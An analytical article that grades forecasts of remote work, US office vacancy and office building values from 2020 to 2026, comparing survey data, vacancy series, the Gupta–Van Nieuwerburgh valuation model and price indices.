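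An earlier round of mandates gives a more direct test. Confino reported that, by the property firm JLL's count, another million American workers became subject to office requirements after Labor Day in 2023. Kastle's entry data had shown office occupancy of 46 to 50.5% in ten large cities for most of that year. *In-person work rates will remain 'flat as a pancake' until 2026* (Thier, 2023) reported that occupancy stayed at 47% after the mandates took effect. JLL had warned that attendance wouldn't jump, because people would be slow to change their habits. A million people are also less than 1% of the workforce, so even perfect compliance might have been hard to see in the occupancy data.

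In the government's labor force survey, the share of people doing any work at home fell by only about one percentage point from 2024 to 2025. The yearly averages from Barrero and colleagues show a similar pattern for 2025 but a less clear one for 2026.

| Education | Change in home share, 2024 to 2025 | Change, 2025 to 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +0.5 points | −1.7 points |
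| One to three years of college | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Four-year degree | −0.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Graduate degree | −1.5 points | −1.8 points |

Mandates may explain part of the larger fall in 2026. They don't obviously explain all of it, because working from home also fell among people without any college education, who seldom have jobs the mandates covered. A weaker job market would let employers enforce old rules more strictly without announcing new ones, and the data can't separate this effect from that of new mandates. If the fall continues at this speed for several years, the executives' 2023 prediction will seem wrong only about timing.

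### Asking executives about their own firms

Executives gave much better answers to a different kind of question. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Atlanta Fed runs with Stanford and the University of Chicago, reaches senior executives at about 500 American businesses a month. In July 2023, it asked what share of "your firm's full-time employees" would be working in each arrangement in five years (quoted by SHRM). Executives expected 72.6% to be fully on site in 2028, down from 75.7% in 2023 and 91.6% in 2018 (Fortune, 2023).

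In July 2023 executives expected slightly less office work at their own firms, but by September most of the chief executives KPMG surveyed expected a full return. Other surveys from that year agree with the July expectations. Fortune (2023) reported that in a survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, only 3% of American chief executives planned to reduce remote work. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the New York Fed asked service firms in its region both what they wanted and what they expected. Their leaders wanted more than three quarters of workers fully on site, nine percentage points more than they had, but didn't expect the balance to change much over the next year. Executives who have to describe the future in one word may well say what they want rather than what they expect.

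The form of the answer matters too. KPMG asked for one description of the future, whereas the Survey of Business Uncertainty asked for percentages that add up to 100. Someone who expects 73% of staff on site, 20% hybrid and 7% remote could truthfully choose "in-office" in KPMG's survey, and a journalist would then count that person as predicting the end of home working. KPMG also surveyed only very large companies, so part of the gap may reflect company size rather than the question.

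In February 2025, after Amazon's order, the same economists asked executives about mandates planned for the next 12 months. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that 12% of firms with hybrid or remote workers planned one, and that more than a quarter of these would require only one to four days a week in the office. In a forecast published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, the economists calculated that the planned mandates would lower the share of days worked at home from 21.2% to 20.8%. They counted one or two days at home as 30% of a week, three or four as 70% and five as 100%, and weighted each firm by its number of employees.

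That is a fall of 0.4 points, at a time when newspapers were reporting many return-to-office orders. Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, who help run the survey, concluded that the orders would "barely move the needle" (Stanford University, 2025). They were about right for 2025. The four changes in the table above range from a rise of half a point to a fall of 1.5 points, so the average can't be far from their figure. The larger fall in 2026 came mostly after the 12 months their forecast covered, but a reader who applied the forecast to the longer term would have been too confident.

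Executives usually know about a mandate at their own firm before anyone else does, so they have little reason to guess. They know roughly as much about other companies as the public does. Their plans for their own firm are useful only over a short period, because firms often plan only about a year ahead.

### Bloom's forecast for 2026

In November 2023, Bloom forecast almost the opposite of what KPMG's executives had predicted. He told Thier that home working would stay at about 28% of days until 2026 and then rise slowly as technology improved. The headline, that working from home would "officially dominate" in 2026, was a much stronger claim than Bloom's.

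The forecast level counts as right under the cut-offs used here. The share was about 26% in July 2026, two points below the forecast and within 10% of it. With January's share of 25%, the forecast would count only as close. Its skill score is 0.99 when compared with a prediction of a full return to the revised 2019 level of about 7%.

But that baseline is too easy. Bloom predicted no change for about two years, which is the same forecast as the rule "everything stays as it is", so it can't beat that rule. Bloom's forecast differed from the rule only in predicting a rise from 2026, and so far home working has fallen in every education group. Bloom gave no date by which the rise should be visible, so this prediction is wrong for now but formally unresolved.

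He also acknowledged that in late 2022 he would have predicted a share of 24 or 25% a year later, when the actual share was about 28%. The share didn't fall to about the level he had expected for 2023 until 2026. After underestimating home working once, he seems to have overcorrected slightly, though his error was still far smaller than that of the executives who expected everyone back.

Bloom explained their mistake by saying that chief executives are successful people, often men in their fifties, who enjoy the office because "their jokes are funny and everyone's nice to them". That may be true, and it fits the small age gap in KPMG's data, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of people gave such different answers in April and September 2024.

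### Promises of permanent remote work

In 2020, companies made the opposite mistake and expected remote work to last. Twitter told its employees in May 2020 that they could work from home forever, but Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and ordered staff back to the office within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg had predicted that half of Facebook's staff would be remote. By 2023 he was saying that engineers "get more done" in the office, and Meta required three days a week there. Even Zoom, whose video calls had made remote meetings routine, wanted its employees in the office two days a week.

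These memorable reversals don't show how often companies broke such promises, because they leave out the firms that quietly kept theirs. Twitter's promise also ended because a new owner disagreed with it, which had little to do with remote work itself.

Amazon's order and Twitter's promise were executives' plans for their own firms. Such plans worked well as evidence in the surveys, which average over hundreds of companies. Thier quotes Bloom as saying in 2023 that some of the hundreds of firms and managers he talked to were moving towards the office and others away from it, and that "on average, they're about flat". One company's plan can change with its chief executive or owner, and a change at one firm often offsets a change at another. A reader who judged the future of the office from Twitter in 2020 would have expected too much remote work, and one who judged it from Amazon in 2024 would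 have expected too little.

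## Did offices empty as much as forecast?

People can work from home without their employer giving up any space. A company whose staff come in three days a week may need nearly as many desks on a busy Tuesday as it did before, and it pays rent for all that space until the lease ends. In July 2023 McKinsey reported that people worldwide were using offices about 30% less than before the pandemic. But it expected demand for office space in the median city to be only 13% lower in 2030 than in 2019, according to CFO Dive. Forecasts of home working therefore need to be distinguished from forecasts of empty offices, which are usually measured by the vacancy rate, the share of office space without a tenant.

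### Six vacancy rates for one country

In 2026 there was no single American office vacancy rate to check a forecast against. At the low end, a release from CoStar (2026), a property data company, put the rate slightly below 14% in the second quarter. CRE Daily's *US Office Vacancy Holds at 14% as Supply Shrinks in Q2 2026* (2026) also gave just under 14%. Three days before CoStar's release, however, *What's Next for the U.S. Office Market?* (Auchincloss, 2026) had attributed a rate of around 18% to CoStar. That figure may belong to another firm's series, since several are near that level.

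The brokerage Marcus & Millichap put the office vacancy rate at 15.8% in June, according to CRE Daily's *Office Vacancy Drops But Market Gaps Widen Across US* (2026). Valerija I.'s *US Office Vacancy Drops, Medical Office Defies Weakness* (2026) gives 17.7% for July, a figure that probably comes from the data firm Yardi. The financial analysis company Moody's put the rate at 21% for the first quarter, according to Bisnow's *Moody's* (2026). The firms also publish net absorption, the change in the amount of space tenants occupy.

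| Data firm | Latest vacancy rate | Before the pandemic | Net absorption, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoStar | Just under 14%, Q2 2026 | About 10% | +17 million sq ft, year to June 2026 |
| Marcus & Millichap | 15.8%, June 2026 | 12.7% (five-year average) | +40.7 million sq ft, first half of 2026 |
| Yardi (probably) | 17.7%, July 2026 | – | – |
| CBRE | 18.3%, Q2 2026 | – | +38.9 million sq ft, year to June 2026 |
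| Cushman & Wakefield | 19.8%, Q3 2026 | About 12% | +15.5 million sq ft, year to September 2026 |
| Moody's | 21%, Q1 2026 | 17% (2020) | Nearly −20 million sq ft, year to March 2026 |

The property firm JLL put office vacancy at 22.5% in the third quarter of 2025, higher than all of these figures, according to GlobeSt's *Office market enters new cycle as vacancy declines* (2025).

Much of the gap comes from what each firm counts as an office. First American's *Why Office Conversions Haven’t Moved the Market...Yet* puts the national stock at the start of 2020 at 7.9 billion square feet, with 9.4% of it vacant, which is close to CoStar's rate for that time. Cushman & Wakefield's stock is much smaller, at about 5.3 billion square feet, based on the figure in *U.S. Office Recovery Broadens* (Durban, 2026) of 95.6 million square feet available for sublet, or 1.8% of the stock. The two vacancy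 rates therefore imply similar amounts of vacant space, since 14% of 7.9 billion is 1.1 billion square feet and 19.8% of 5.3 billion is 1.05 billion.

So the two firms count nearly the same amount of empty space, but their vacancy rates differ because they divide it by different totals. The extra 2.6 billion square feet in the larger total must be almost fully occupied, as would be expected of buildings that companies own and use themselves, for example.

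The firms also agree more closely on how much the vacancy rate has risen since the pandemic than on the rate itself. CoStar and Moody's both show a rise of about four percentage points and Marcus & Millichap shows about three, but Cushman & Wakefield shows nearly eight. The fairest test of a forecast is therefore to compare it with the forecaster's own data. Moody's prediction of 24%, for example, would be ten points off by CoStar's measure but nearly right by JLL's.

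### Moody's forecast of a 24% peak

In June 2024 Moody's forecast that office vacancy would peak at about 24% in early 2026, within a range of 22 to 28%. That was four points above the rate at the beginning of 2024. Two of its economists, Tom LaSalvia and Todd Metcalfe, told CFO Dive that employers had little incentive to go back to the old arrangement, because home working didn't seem to have hurt productivity much in many industries and smaller offices would save them money. They also said vacancy could be reduced because many companies planned to have people in more often during 2024, and because falling building values would eventually make it worthwhile to convert or demolish empty blocks.

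Moody's own figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 21%. The forecast got the direction right, and its size counts as close under the cut-offs used here, because the outcome was just below the bottom of the range and an eighth below the central estimate.

That grade is generous, because most of the 24% was already there when Moody's made the forecast. It predicted a rise of four points and got a rise of one. Someone who had simply assumed that vacancy would stay at 20% would have done far better:

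skill = 1 − (24 − 21)² ÷ (20 − 21)² = 1 − 9 ÷ 1 = −8

Against the opposite baseline, a return to the 2020 vacancy rate of 17%, the forecast's skill is 0.44. Moody's was right that offices wouldn't fill up again, but it badly overestimated how many more would empty.

The forecast began to go wrong almost immediately. Botros (2024) reported in July that vacancy had reached 20.1%, the first rate above 20% that Moody's had recorded. Vacancy then had to rise by more than half a point every quarter to reach 24% on time, but it dipped to 20% in the third quarter. Moody's still expected the peak in late 2025 or early 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Office vacancy peak could be a year away after slight decline* (2024).

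We can't judge the forecast's timing yet. The 21% vacancy rate was a record, but Bisnow reported that Moody's expected vacancy to keep rising through 2026 as more leases expired. A peak by about the end of the year would still count as close to the forecast.

### Cushman & Wakefield's forecast for 2030

Cushman & Wakefield's *Obsolescence Equals Opportunity*, published in February 2023, predicted a surplus of 330 million square feet by the end of the decade in buildings that no longer suited tenants. *Office vacancy will increase by 55% by the end of the decade* (Bove, 2023) reported that remote and hybrid work would account for this surplus, and that another 740 million square feet would be empty from "natural" causes. The vacancy rate would rise from around 12% in 2019 to around 18% by 2030.

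The vacancy rate had already soared by the time of the forecast, to 18.2% according to Bisnow's *1.4B SF Of U.S. Office Will Be Obsolete By 2030*. So Cushman & Wakefield expected the rate in 2030 to be about the same as in early 2023, but readers who saw only the 55% would have thought that most of the rise was still to come. David Smith, one of the firm's researchers, said in CoStar News' *US Office Market Imbalance Could Mean 330 Million Square Feet of Opportunity* (2023) that vacancy would rise for the next year or so and then come down slowly. He dismissed the popular stories that nothing was wrong and that vacancy was headed for 25 or 30%.

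Smith's account has held up fairly well so far. Vacancy rose to about 20% and stopped. Durban describes the second quarter of 2026 as the eighth in a row in which vacancy was largely flat, so the rise ended in about the middle of 2024, a few months later than Smith had suggested. The slow decline took longer to start. Cushman & Wakefield dates the peak to the third quarter of 2025 and finds that vacancy has fallen 0.3 points since. To reach 18% by the end of 2030, it would have to fall by about 0.4 points a year, only slightly faster than now.

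The forecast is formally unresolved, and its target is slightly imprecise. The "about 18%" was closer to 19%, since 330 million plus 740 million square feet is 18.8% of the 5.7 billion that Cushman & Wakefield expected to exist in 2030.

If the rate does end up there, it may be because two errors cancelled out. The firm expected tenants to occupy 4.6 billion square feet in 2030. GlobeSt (2023) reported that it assumed a fall in space per employee from 190 to 165 square feet, and CoStar News that it assumed 6% growth in office employment. The growth hasn't come. According to CRE Daily, office-using employment was on course in 2026 for another fall after four years of declines. At a vacancy rate of 19.8%, a stock of 5.3 billion square feet leaves about 4.25 billion occupied, some 8% below the forecast. But the stock is also smaller than the firm expected, and that has kept the vacancy rate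 down. (Cushman & Wakefield may also have changed which buildings it counts, so the comparison is rough.)

Smith called 13% a healthy vacancy rate. The current rate is 6.8 points higher, which implies a surplus of about 360 million square feet on today's stock of office space, not far from the predicted 330 million. It is harder to tell how much of that surplus remote work caused, since four years of falling office employment would have emptied some of it anyway.

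The larger numbers in the same study were estimates of obsolescence, not vacancy. Bisnow's headline of 1.4 billion obsolete square feet, a quarter of all American offices, referred to space that was becoming undesirable and would need new investment or a new use, though it could still have tenants.

### An 80% return, and McKinsey's cities

In December 2020, CBRE's chief executive, Bob Sulentic, predicted on television that at least 80% of occupancy would return to offices, according to GlobeSt. He gave no date, so the timing can't be judged, and whether the 80% figure was right depends on how "occupancy" is defined.

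If Sulentic meant rented space, the forecast was right but very hard to get wrong. CBRE's vacancy rate reached 19% in the third quarter of 2024, a level last seen in 1992, according to Facilities Dive, so tenants still held 81% of all office space. Cushman & Wakefield's 2019 rate implies that tenants occupied about 88% of space before the pandemic. Keeping 80% of that would have meant a vacancy rate of about 30%, so the forecast would have been right even if vacancy had risen much further.

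If Sulentic meant people, the forecast was wrong. GlobeSt's *Office pricing softens across major markets despite declining vacancy* (2026) cites attendance figures from 38% to 66%, averaging 55%. The first meaning seems more likely, because Sulentic also expected companies to let employees work at home a few days a week. Someone who works at home two days in five is at the office only 60% of the time.

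McKinsey's estimates are clearer, but they are for 2030, so they can't be graded yet. Besides the 13% fall in the median city, they include a severe scenario, reported by CFO Dive, in which demand in the hardest-hit city would fall by 38%. McKinsey (2023) also estimated the effect on building values in the nine cities it studied. Some American downtowns have already lost more tenants than the median city was expected to lose. In downtown Chicago, vacancy by CBRE's count was 28% in mid-2026, compared with 13.8% before the pandemic, according to The Real Deal's *Downtown Chicago office vacancy dips for first time since pandemic* (2026). If the total amount of office space there hadn't changed, tenants would be occupying about 16% less of it than before the pandemic.

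### Why vacancy began to fall

The office market began to recover in the second half of 2025, and even firms that track it continuously were late to see it. CoStar, which has some of the best data in the industry, got the direction wrong less than a year ahead. In the summer of 2025, it still expected tenants to give up a net 4 million square feet over the following four quarters. That October, after the strongest quarter since 2019, CoStar (2025) changed this to a gain of 10 million. It had also expected vacancy to keep rising until late 2026. *US office forecast brightens as demand steadies, obsolete space removed* (Mobley, 2026) dropped that forecast in February 2026. By then it was clear that vacancy had probably peaked at 14.2% in mid-2025.

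Forecasts made after the turn have done well. In December 2025 Marcus & Millichap predicted a rate of 15.9% by the end of 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Office use climbs while available space shrinks* (2025), and by June the rate was already 15.8%. CBRE (2026) first estimated 18.1% for the end of the year and now expects 18%. These series typically move by a few tenths of a point a quarter, so a forecast made one year ahead is unlikely to miss by much.

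A vacancy rate can fall because tenants take more space or because there is less space to take. CoStar's figures for the year to June 2026 allow us to separate the two. Tenants occupied 17 million square feet more than a year earlier, and the total stock shrank by 7 million:

change in empty space = change in stock − change in occupied space = −7 − 17 = −24 million square feet

On a stock of about 7.9 billion square feet, that is a fall of 0.3 percentage points, which matches the decline CoStar reported. By this count, demand accounted for about 70% of the decline.

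This overstates the role of demand, though, because in an ordinary year the stock would have grown. Cushman & Wakefield reports that developers have completed an average of 12.2 million square feet a quarter since 2000, or about 49 million a year. Durban puts completions in the year to June 2026 at 15.6 million. If developers had built another 33 million, the same growth in demand would have left about 9 million more square feet empty than a year before. The calculation mixes two firms' data and is approximate, but CBRE's *U.S. Real Estate Market Outlook 2026* reaches a similar conclusion for 2025. Net absorption that year was 14% below its 30-year average, and vacancy fell only because developers added so little new space. It was the first year since CBRE's records began in 1988 in which demolitions and conversions removed more space than developers completed.

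Removals of office space are still small. Mobley counts more than 35 million square feet removed in 2025, about 10 million above the usual annual amount. First American finds that owners in major markets converted only about 52 million square feet to other uses in five years, or 0.7% of the stock. The biggest change was that developers stopped building offices.

Most of the evidence favours a modest recovery in demand. CoStar, CBRE, Cushman & Wakefield and Marcus & Millichap all report that occupied space is growing, but a gain of 17 million square feet over a year is only about 0.2% of the stock. Moody's found that occupied space fell in 10 of the 13 quarters to March 2026, perhaps because it covers different buildings and a slightly different period. Early estimates are also unreliable. Durban reported a small net loss of 360,000 square feet for the second quarter of 2026, but three months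 later Cushman & Wakefield said that all of the past five quarters had been positive, so it must have revised that loss away.

### The best buildings and the rest

Vacancy also differed widely between buildings, which national averages don't show. The country had a billion square feet of empty offices in 2026, but CBRE put second-quarter vacancy in prime buildings, the best in each market, at 12.3%, six points below the overall rate. In Midtown Manhattan's prime buildings it was 2.2%.

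The evidence is less consistent for Class A, a broader category of higher-quality buildings that includes many ordinary towers. Cushman & Wakefield finds that Class A vacancy fell by 0.6 percentage points in a year, faster than overall vacancy, and that these buildings accounted for two thirds of all leasing in the third quarter, up from a ten-year average of 61%. However, CRE Daily, reporting on the Marcus & Millichap data, describes Class A buildings as more troubled than Class B and C ones. Both could be right if the best Class A buildings are filling while weaker ones stay empty.

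Even in 2023, much of the vacant space was in a small share of buildings. Bisnow reported Cushman & Wakefield's finding that buildings at least half empty made up 7.5% of the stock, and that without them the national vacancy rate would have been 12% instead of 18.2%. Those figures imply that these buildings were about 95% empty on average, which seems high. Still, this concentration explains why demolition can noticeably lower the vacancy rate even when it removes little space, since most of the space in a nearly empty building is vacant.

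### Manhattan, San Francisco and the AI firms

The recovery is also concentrated in a few cities. According to GlobeSt's *Office reaches post pandemic equilibrium as absorption matches new supply* (2026), the property firm Colliers counted 18.6 million square feet of net absorption nationwide in 2025. Manhattan accounted for 15.6 million of it, a record for the borough, and the rest of the country added 3 million. *Manhattan’s Available Office Supply Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (Schiavo, 2026) reported that tenants leased just over 10 million square feet in Manhattan in the third quarter of 2026.

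Cushman & Wakefield describes the 2026 recovery as broad-based, and 52 of the 92 markets it tracks gained occupied space over the past year. But the eight markets with the largest gains added 22.1 million square feet, more than the national net gain of 15.5 million, so the other 84 together must have lost more than 6 million. The eight included two Manhattan districts, which together gained 8.3 million, and San Francisco, which gained 3.5 million.

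San Francisco had been one of the American cities with the highest office vacancy rates. According to CBRE figures in The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026), its rate fell from 34.7% to about 29.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the largest drop of any major American city. AI companies had signed 30% of the leases by volume since 2023 and accounted for more than three quarters of net absorption. Anthropic alone now has more than a million square feet in the city. If AI companies' share of absorption was the same over that year, the vacancy rate would have fallen by only about one percentage point without them.

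AI accounted for only part of the demand in San Francisco. AI companies wanted 3.1 million of the 8.9 million square feet that tenants were looking for in the middle of 2026, and the city government signed the largest lease in almost a decade, for 502,000 square feet. San Francisco's vacancy rate fell five percentage points but was still higher than downtown Chicago's, which fell only 0.6 points in its first decline in 15 quarters.

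A 2020 forecast of San Francisco's offices based on remote work trends would have missed this, because the new tenants came for reasons that had little to do with where people prefer to work. The AI industry also makes the next few years hard to predict. CoStar's August 2026 forecast has vacancy declining slowly after 2026, but Phil Mobley, who runs its office analysis, thinks the risks are mostly on the downside, since advances in AI could let companies produce more without hiring more office workers. He thinks the forecast could also be too gloomy if companies keep taking more space without adding staff, as they have lately.

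## Did office buildings lose the value that was forecast?

The price of an office building depends on the rent buyers expect over many years, so it can fall long before the tenants leave. The best-known forecast of that loss, *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* (Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), estimates that New York's offices will lose 46% of their value in the long run and puts the national loss at $556.8 billion. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in February 2026, almost four years after a first draft put New York's loss at 28%.

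### How the model values a building

Few owners sold office buildings during the pandemic, and private owners hold about 80% of office stock, so the researchers calculated prices from leases rather than looking them up. The October 2024 draft by Gupta and colleagues, which reached the same main results as the published paper, describes the steps.

The lease data cover 105 American office markets and come from CompStak, a platform where brokers exchange lease terms. After inflation, annual rent from leases in force fell by 15.3% between December 2019 and December 2023. About two thirds of the decline came from tenants leasing less space. But only 44.5% of the leases had come up for renewal by then. If the remaining tenants cut back just as much when their leases came up, the total fall in rent would be 15.3% ÷ 0.445, or about 34%. The same calculation for New York gives 38%.

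The full model replaces this shortcut with a year-by-year simulation in which about 14% of leases expire each year. In an ordinary economic expansion, New York tenants renew 85% of the expiring space and owners find tenants for 18% of the vacant space. While companies are adjusting to remote work, those figures drop to 45% and 9%, and rents on new leases fall by about 2% a year instead of growing. The owner's income is rent minus running costs. Nearly half of those costs stay the same however empty the building is, so income falls faster than rent.

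The researchers treat the shift to remote work as permanent but the adjustment to it as temporary. In their model, the adjustment has a 0.875 probability of continuing each year, so it lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.875) = 8 years on average. They inferred this probability from share prices. Three listed companies that own mainly top-quality New York offices lost 36% of their share value in 2020, or about 23% once the effect of their debts is removed. The researchers chose the probability that made top-quality buildings in the model lose the same 23%.

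The last step is to set the discount rate, the yearly return that buyers require for waiting and taking risk. The researchers matched it to returns on Treasury bills and shares before 2020, with a larger reward for risk in recessions. A building's value is its expected future income, discounted at these rates and added up over all the paths the economy might take.

A simpler formula, which the researchers also use, shows how rent and the discount rate each affect the price. If income grows at a steady rate *G* and buyers require a return of *R*, then

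price = income ÷ (*R* − *G*)

Take an invented building with $10 million of rent and $4 million of fixed costs. Buyers require 8% and expect growth of 2%.

| Case | Income | *R* − *G* | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $6.0 million | 6% | $100 million | – |
| Rent falls by 12% | $4.8 million | 6% | $80 million | −20% |
| Buyers require 9% | $6.0 million | 7% | $85.7 million | −14% |
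| Both | $4.8 million | 7% | $68.6 million | −31% |

Someone who saw only the final price couldn't tell how much of the loss came from weaker tenant demand and how much from the higher return investors required. The real forecast is hard to test for the same reason.

In the full model, New York office values fall 46.7% in 2020 alone and are still 46.5% below their 2019 level, on average, in 2030. There is a 39% chance in the model that the adjustment lasts until at least 2030, in which case the loss is 66.6%. The best buildings lose 13% on average by 2030, while the rest lose 76%.

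### Why the estimate rose from 28% to 46%

Mui (2022) reported on the first draft in the press article *The office buildings that form the bedrock of big cities*. A working paper by Gupta and colleagues followed later that year, and two more drafts appeared in 2023.

| Draft | Lease data up to | Average long-run fall | Fall if the remote-work phase lasts | National loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | December 2021 | 28% by 2029 | 38% | About $500 billion |
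| Later in 2022 | – | 39% | – | $453 billion |
| February 2023 | May 2022 | 39% by 2029 | 60% | $413 billion |
| May 2023 | December 2022 | 44% by 2029 | 52% | $506 billion |
| October 2024 | December 2023 | 46% by 2030 | 67% | $557 billion |

Worse lease data explain at least part of the jump from 28% to 39%. Mui reported that lease revenue had fallen by 8% by December 2021. In their February 2023 draft, Gupta and colleagues reported a fall of 16.9% by May 2022. The estimated loss for 2020 also grew, from about a third to 45%, because offices' value in 2020 depends on how much income buyers should have expected afterwards, and the data from 2022 lowered that figure.

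The next increase, to 44%, came in the May 2023 draft by Gupta and colleagues, which added seven months of leases and raised the yearly chance of remote work continuing from 0.82 to 0.94. That lengthened its expected duration from under six years to almost 17. Strangely, the estimated loss if remote work continued fell from 60% to 52%. Presumably each year of remote work was now estimated to do less harm, so it took more years to reproduce the same fall in share prices. *The $500 billion ‘Office real estate apocalypse’* (Botros, 2023) attributed the higher figure to falling rents, occupancy and renewals while interest rates were rising.

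The last revision, to 46%, changed the model's structure more than its result. Earlier drafts had allowed for a return to pre-pandemic office work, whereas the 2024 version allowed only for the adjustment to remote work to end. It also dropped from its main discount rate a remote-work risk factor, based on the returns of shares such as Zoom's minus those of airlines and similar companies. The forecast loss grew even though the new lease data showed a smaller fall in revenue, 15.3% up to December 2023 compared with 18.5% up to December 2022. The measured fall was smaller partly because CompStak's records had grown in the meantime.

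At least the last three drafts fit the model to the same share prices from 2020, so the estimates of 28, 39, 44 and 46% are not all independent. They seem to be converging on the true figure, but the shared data makes that less convincing.

The national figures are even less reliable. The first draft's $500 billion was 28% of about $1.8 trillion, while the $413 billion was 39% of about $1.1 trillion, so the researchers had greatly lowered their estimate of what the country's offices were worth in 2019. The two latest figures are losses up to 2022 and 2023, not long-run losses. They also use New York's ratio of value to rent for every market except San Francisco and Charlotte. The 2024 draft gives Dallas a loss of 42% using that ratio, but the loss would be about 21% using Charlotte's.

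### Prices, defaults and sales so far

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the central thesis has held up, according to Columbia Business School, where he teaches. He said in 2026 that "office buildings are defaulting on their mortgages, with staggering losses, literally every day", and described the process in nearly the same words as in 2022, when he called it a slow train wreck.

Many office borrowers have defaulted. The Real Deal's *CMBS delinquencies hit record with $25B past maturity* (2026) reported that 12.34% of office loans in commercial mortgage-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of property loans) were delinquent in January, the highest rate since the data firm Trepp began tracking it in 2000. The rate was still 12.33% in October, according to Multi-Housing News' *2026 CMBS Delinquency Rates* (2026). Another firm, CRED iQ, put the rate at 13.2% in August, according to Mulcahy's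 *Office CMBS Delinquency Rate at Highest Level This Decade* (2026).

But a few very large loans can move these rates. *Office Delinquency Surges to Record High* (CRE Daily) attributes much of January's record to two New York towers with loans of $940 million and $835 million. Delinquency looks much lower among loans held by banks. *Commercial mortgage delinquencies rise, led by office-loan stress* (Once, 2026) gives a rate of 1.23% for banks' commercial mortgages in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all kinds of property and counts only loans at least 90 days late or no longer accruing interest, so differences in definition explain part of the gap. Banks can also extend a troubled loan and avoid recording a loss.

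Defaults are a poor measure of office values, because an owner whose rents cover the interest can keep paying for years and may not default until the loan matures. Gupta and colleagues note that a typical owner borrowed about 65% of an office building's price before 2020. If the building then lost 46% of its value, the owner would owe more than it was worth. Yet nearly 88% of securitized office debt isn't delinquent.

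Prices are better evidence. Green Street, a property research firm, has an index of property values that excludes the effect of debt. Office prices on this index were 34% below their 2022 peak in July 2026, the largest fall of any property type, according to Orion's *Green Street* (2026). The index is not adjusted for inflation, unlike the model's values. Assuming consumer prices have risen 17% since the peak, the real fall is 1 − 0.66 ÷ 1.17, or about 44%. That is close to the 41% national loss that the 2024 draft gives for the end of 2023, although the starting dates differ.

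Some individual sales show much larger losses. GlobeSt's *Three pricing benchmarks agree CRE price recovery is a story of winners* (2026) describes a Virginia office property that sold for about $40 million, roughly 60% below its 2008 price. We can't infer much about the average building from one such sale, or from a record price for a Manhattan tower.

Other price measures look better. CoStar's *Commercial property prices rise but some office discounts persist* reported that office prices rose 9.9% over the year to March 2026, the largest increase among the four main property types. CoStar compares successive sales of the same building and gives large buildings more weight. Office sales were also substantial, at nearly $57 billion for the first ten months of the year, according to Cornfield's *Flight to Quality Deepens Divide Among Major U.S. Office Markets* (2026), and demand was strongest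 for premium space. Appraisers, who tend to react more slowly than buyers, lowered office values by another 3.1% in 2025, according to Aberdeen Investments' *North America real estate market outlook Q2 2026* (2026). MetLife Investment Management's *2026 Commercial Real Estate Outlook* nevertheless dates the low point in a widely used appraisal index to the second quarter of 2025.

A recovery from the low doesn't refute the forecast. A building that has lost 40% of its value and then gains 10% is still worth 34% less than before. The high prices of the best buildings are also consistent with it, since the model predicted that they would lose much less than the others.

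The best argument against the forecast is that rents in New York have held up better than the model assumed. In the model, the city's lease revenue fell 24.1% by the end of 2023, but the researchers' own data showed a fall of 18.8%. Since then, Manhattan has had record growth in occupied space, and *CMBS Distress Shifts Away From New York* (Mulcahy, 2026) reported in November that loan distress was moving elsewhere. If rents end up well above the model's path, a large fall in prices would need another explanation.

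The model allows for good outcomes because the adjustment has a 12.5% chance of ending in any year, and Manhattan's may have ended early. That is a fair defense of the forecast, but it means that either a recovery or a collapse could fit it, so only the 46% average can be tested.

### Remote work or higher interest rates?

Rising interest rates could also explain the fall in office prices. Prices peaked in 2022, two years after the offices emptied, and fell as the Federal Reserve raised rates. The model barely accounts for this, because its discount rates come from before 2020. Its capitalization rate (a building's income divided by its price) rises only from 5.8% in 2019 to a long-run average of 6.2%. According to a footnote in the 2024 draft, the market's actual rate rose from 4.5% to 9% between 2019 and 2023. That doubling would halve a building's price even if its income didn't change.

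Interest rates have stayed high. Green Street's *Commercial Property Prods Along* (2026) attributes weak prices partly to ten-year Treasury yields of around 4.5%. Bisnow's *Commercial Property Prices Fall In April, Still Up 3.1% YOY* reports that the Iran conflict pushed yields up again.

One way to separate the two causes is to compare offices with other buildings, whose owners face the same interest rates but didn't lose tenants to remote work. Colliers' *Commercial Property Values Post 4% Annual Gain* gives Green Street's figures for May 2026.

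| Property type | Fall from peak | Fall in offices relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 34% | – |
| Apartments | 19% | 19% |
| Industrial buildings | 11% | 26% |
| Malls and strip centers | Close to none | About 34% |

(The last column divides what remains of office values by what remains of the other type's. For industrial buildings, 0.66 ÷ 0.89 = 0.74.)

By this method, offices have lost between a fifth and a third of their value since 2022 for reasons specific to offices. That is a large loss, but less than 46%. The comparison with apartments is imperfect because an oversupply of new ones lowered apartment prices too. It also leaves out what offices lost to remote work between 2019 and 2022, so the full effect is probably larger.

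Defaults follow a similar pattern. Colliers argues in *Office CMBS Delinquencies Hit Record Highs, Breaking from Post-GFC Trends* that the main cause is difficulty refinancing, not a widespread failure of the buildings as businesses. Yet Trepp's October delinquency rate was 12.3% for offices and only 1.1% for industrial property. Evidently, high interest rates lead owners to default only when the building also has poor prospects.

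Comparing the fall in prices with the fall in income gives interest rates a larger role in the loss. In January 2026, Capital Economics' *Five key calls for US commercial real estate in 2026* (2026) forecast that office income would fall just over 10% from its peak. If income fell by 10% and prices by 35%, about three quarters of the price fall came from buyers requiring higher yields. But buyers also require higher yields when they expect rents to keep falling, and remote work is one reason to expect that. Remote work probably caused at least half of the loss since 2022, though these figures don't give a precise share.

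### Forecasts from Capital Economics and Moody's

Capital Economics, a research firm, made one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. In June 2023 its property economist, Kiran Raichura, predicted that office values would fall by 35% by the end of 2025 and probably wouldn't recover by 2040 (Botros 2023, *The office real estate crash will be so sharp and deep*). Office values were 35% below their 2022 peak at the end of 2025, according to Green Street's index (CRE Daily, *Property Prices Post 2% Gain in 2025*).

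Six months later, Raichura forecast a steeper fall of more than 40% by the same date, because he thought interest rates would stay higher for longer (Fortune, 2023). He was right about the rates, but his original forecast was more accurate.

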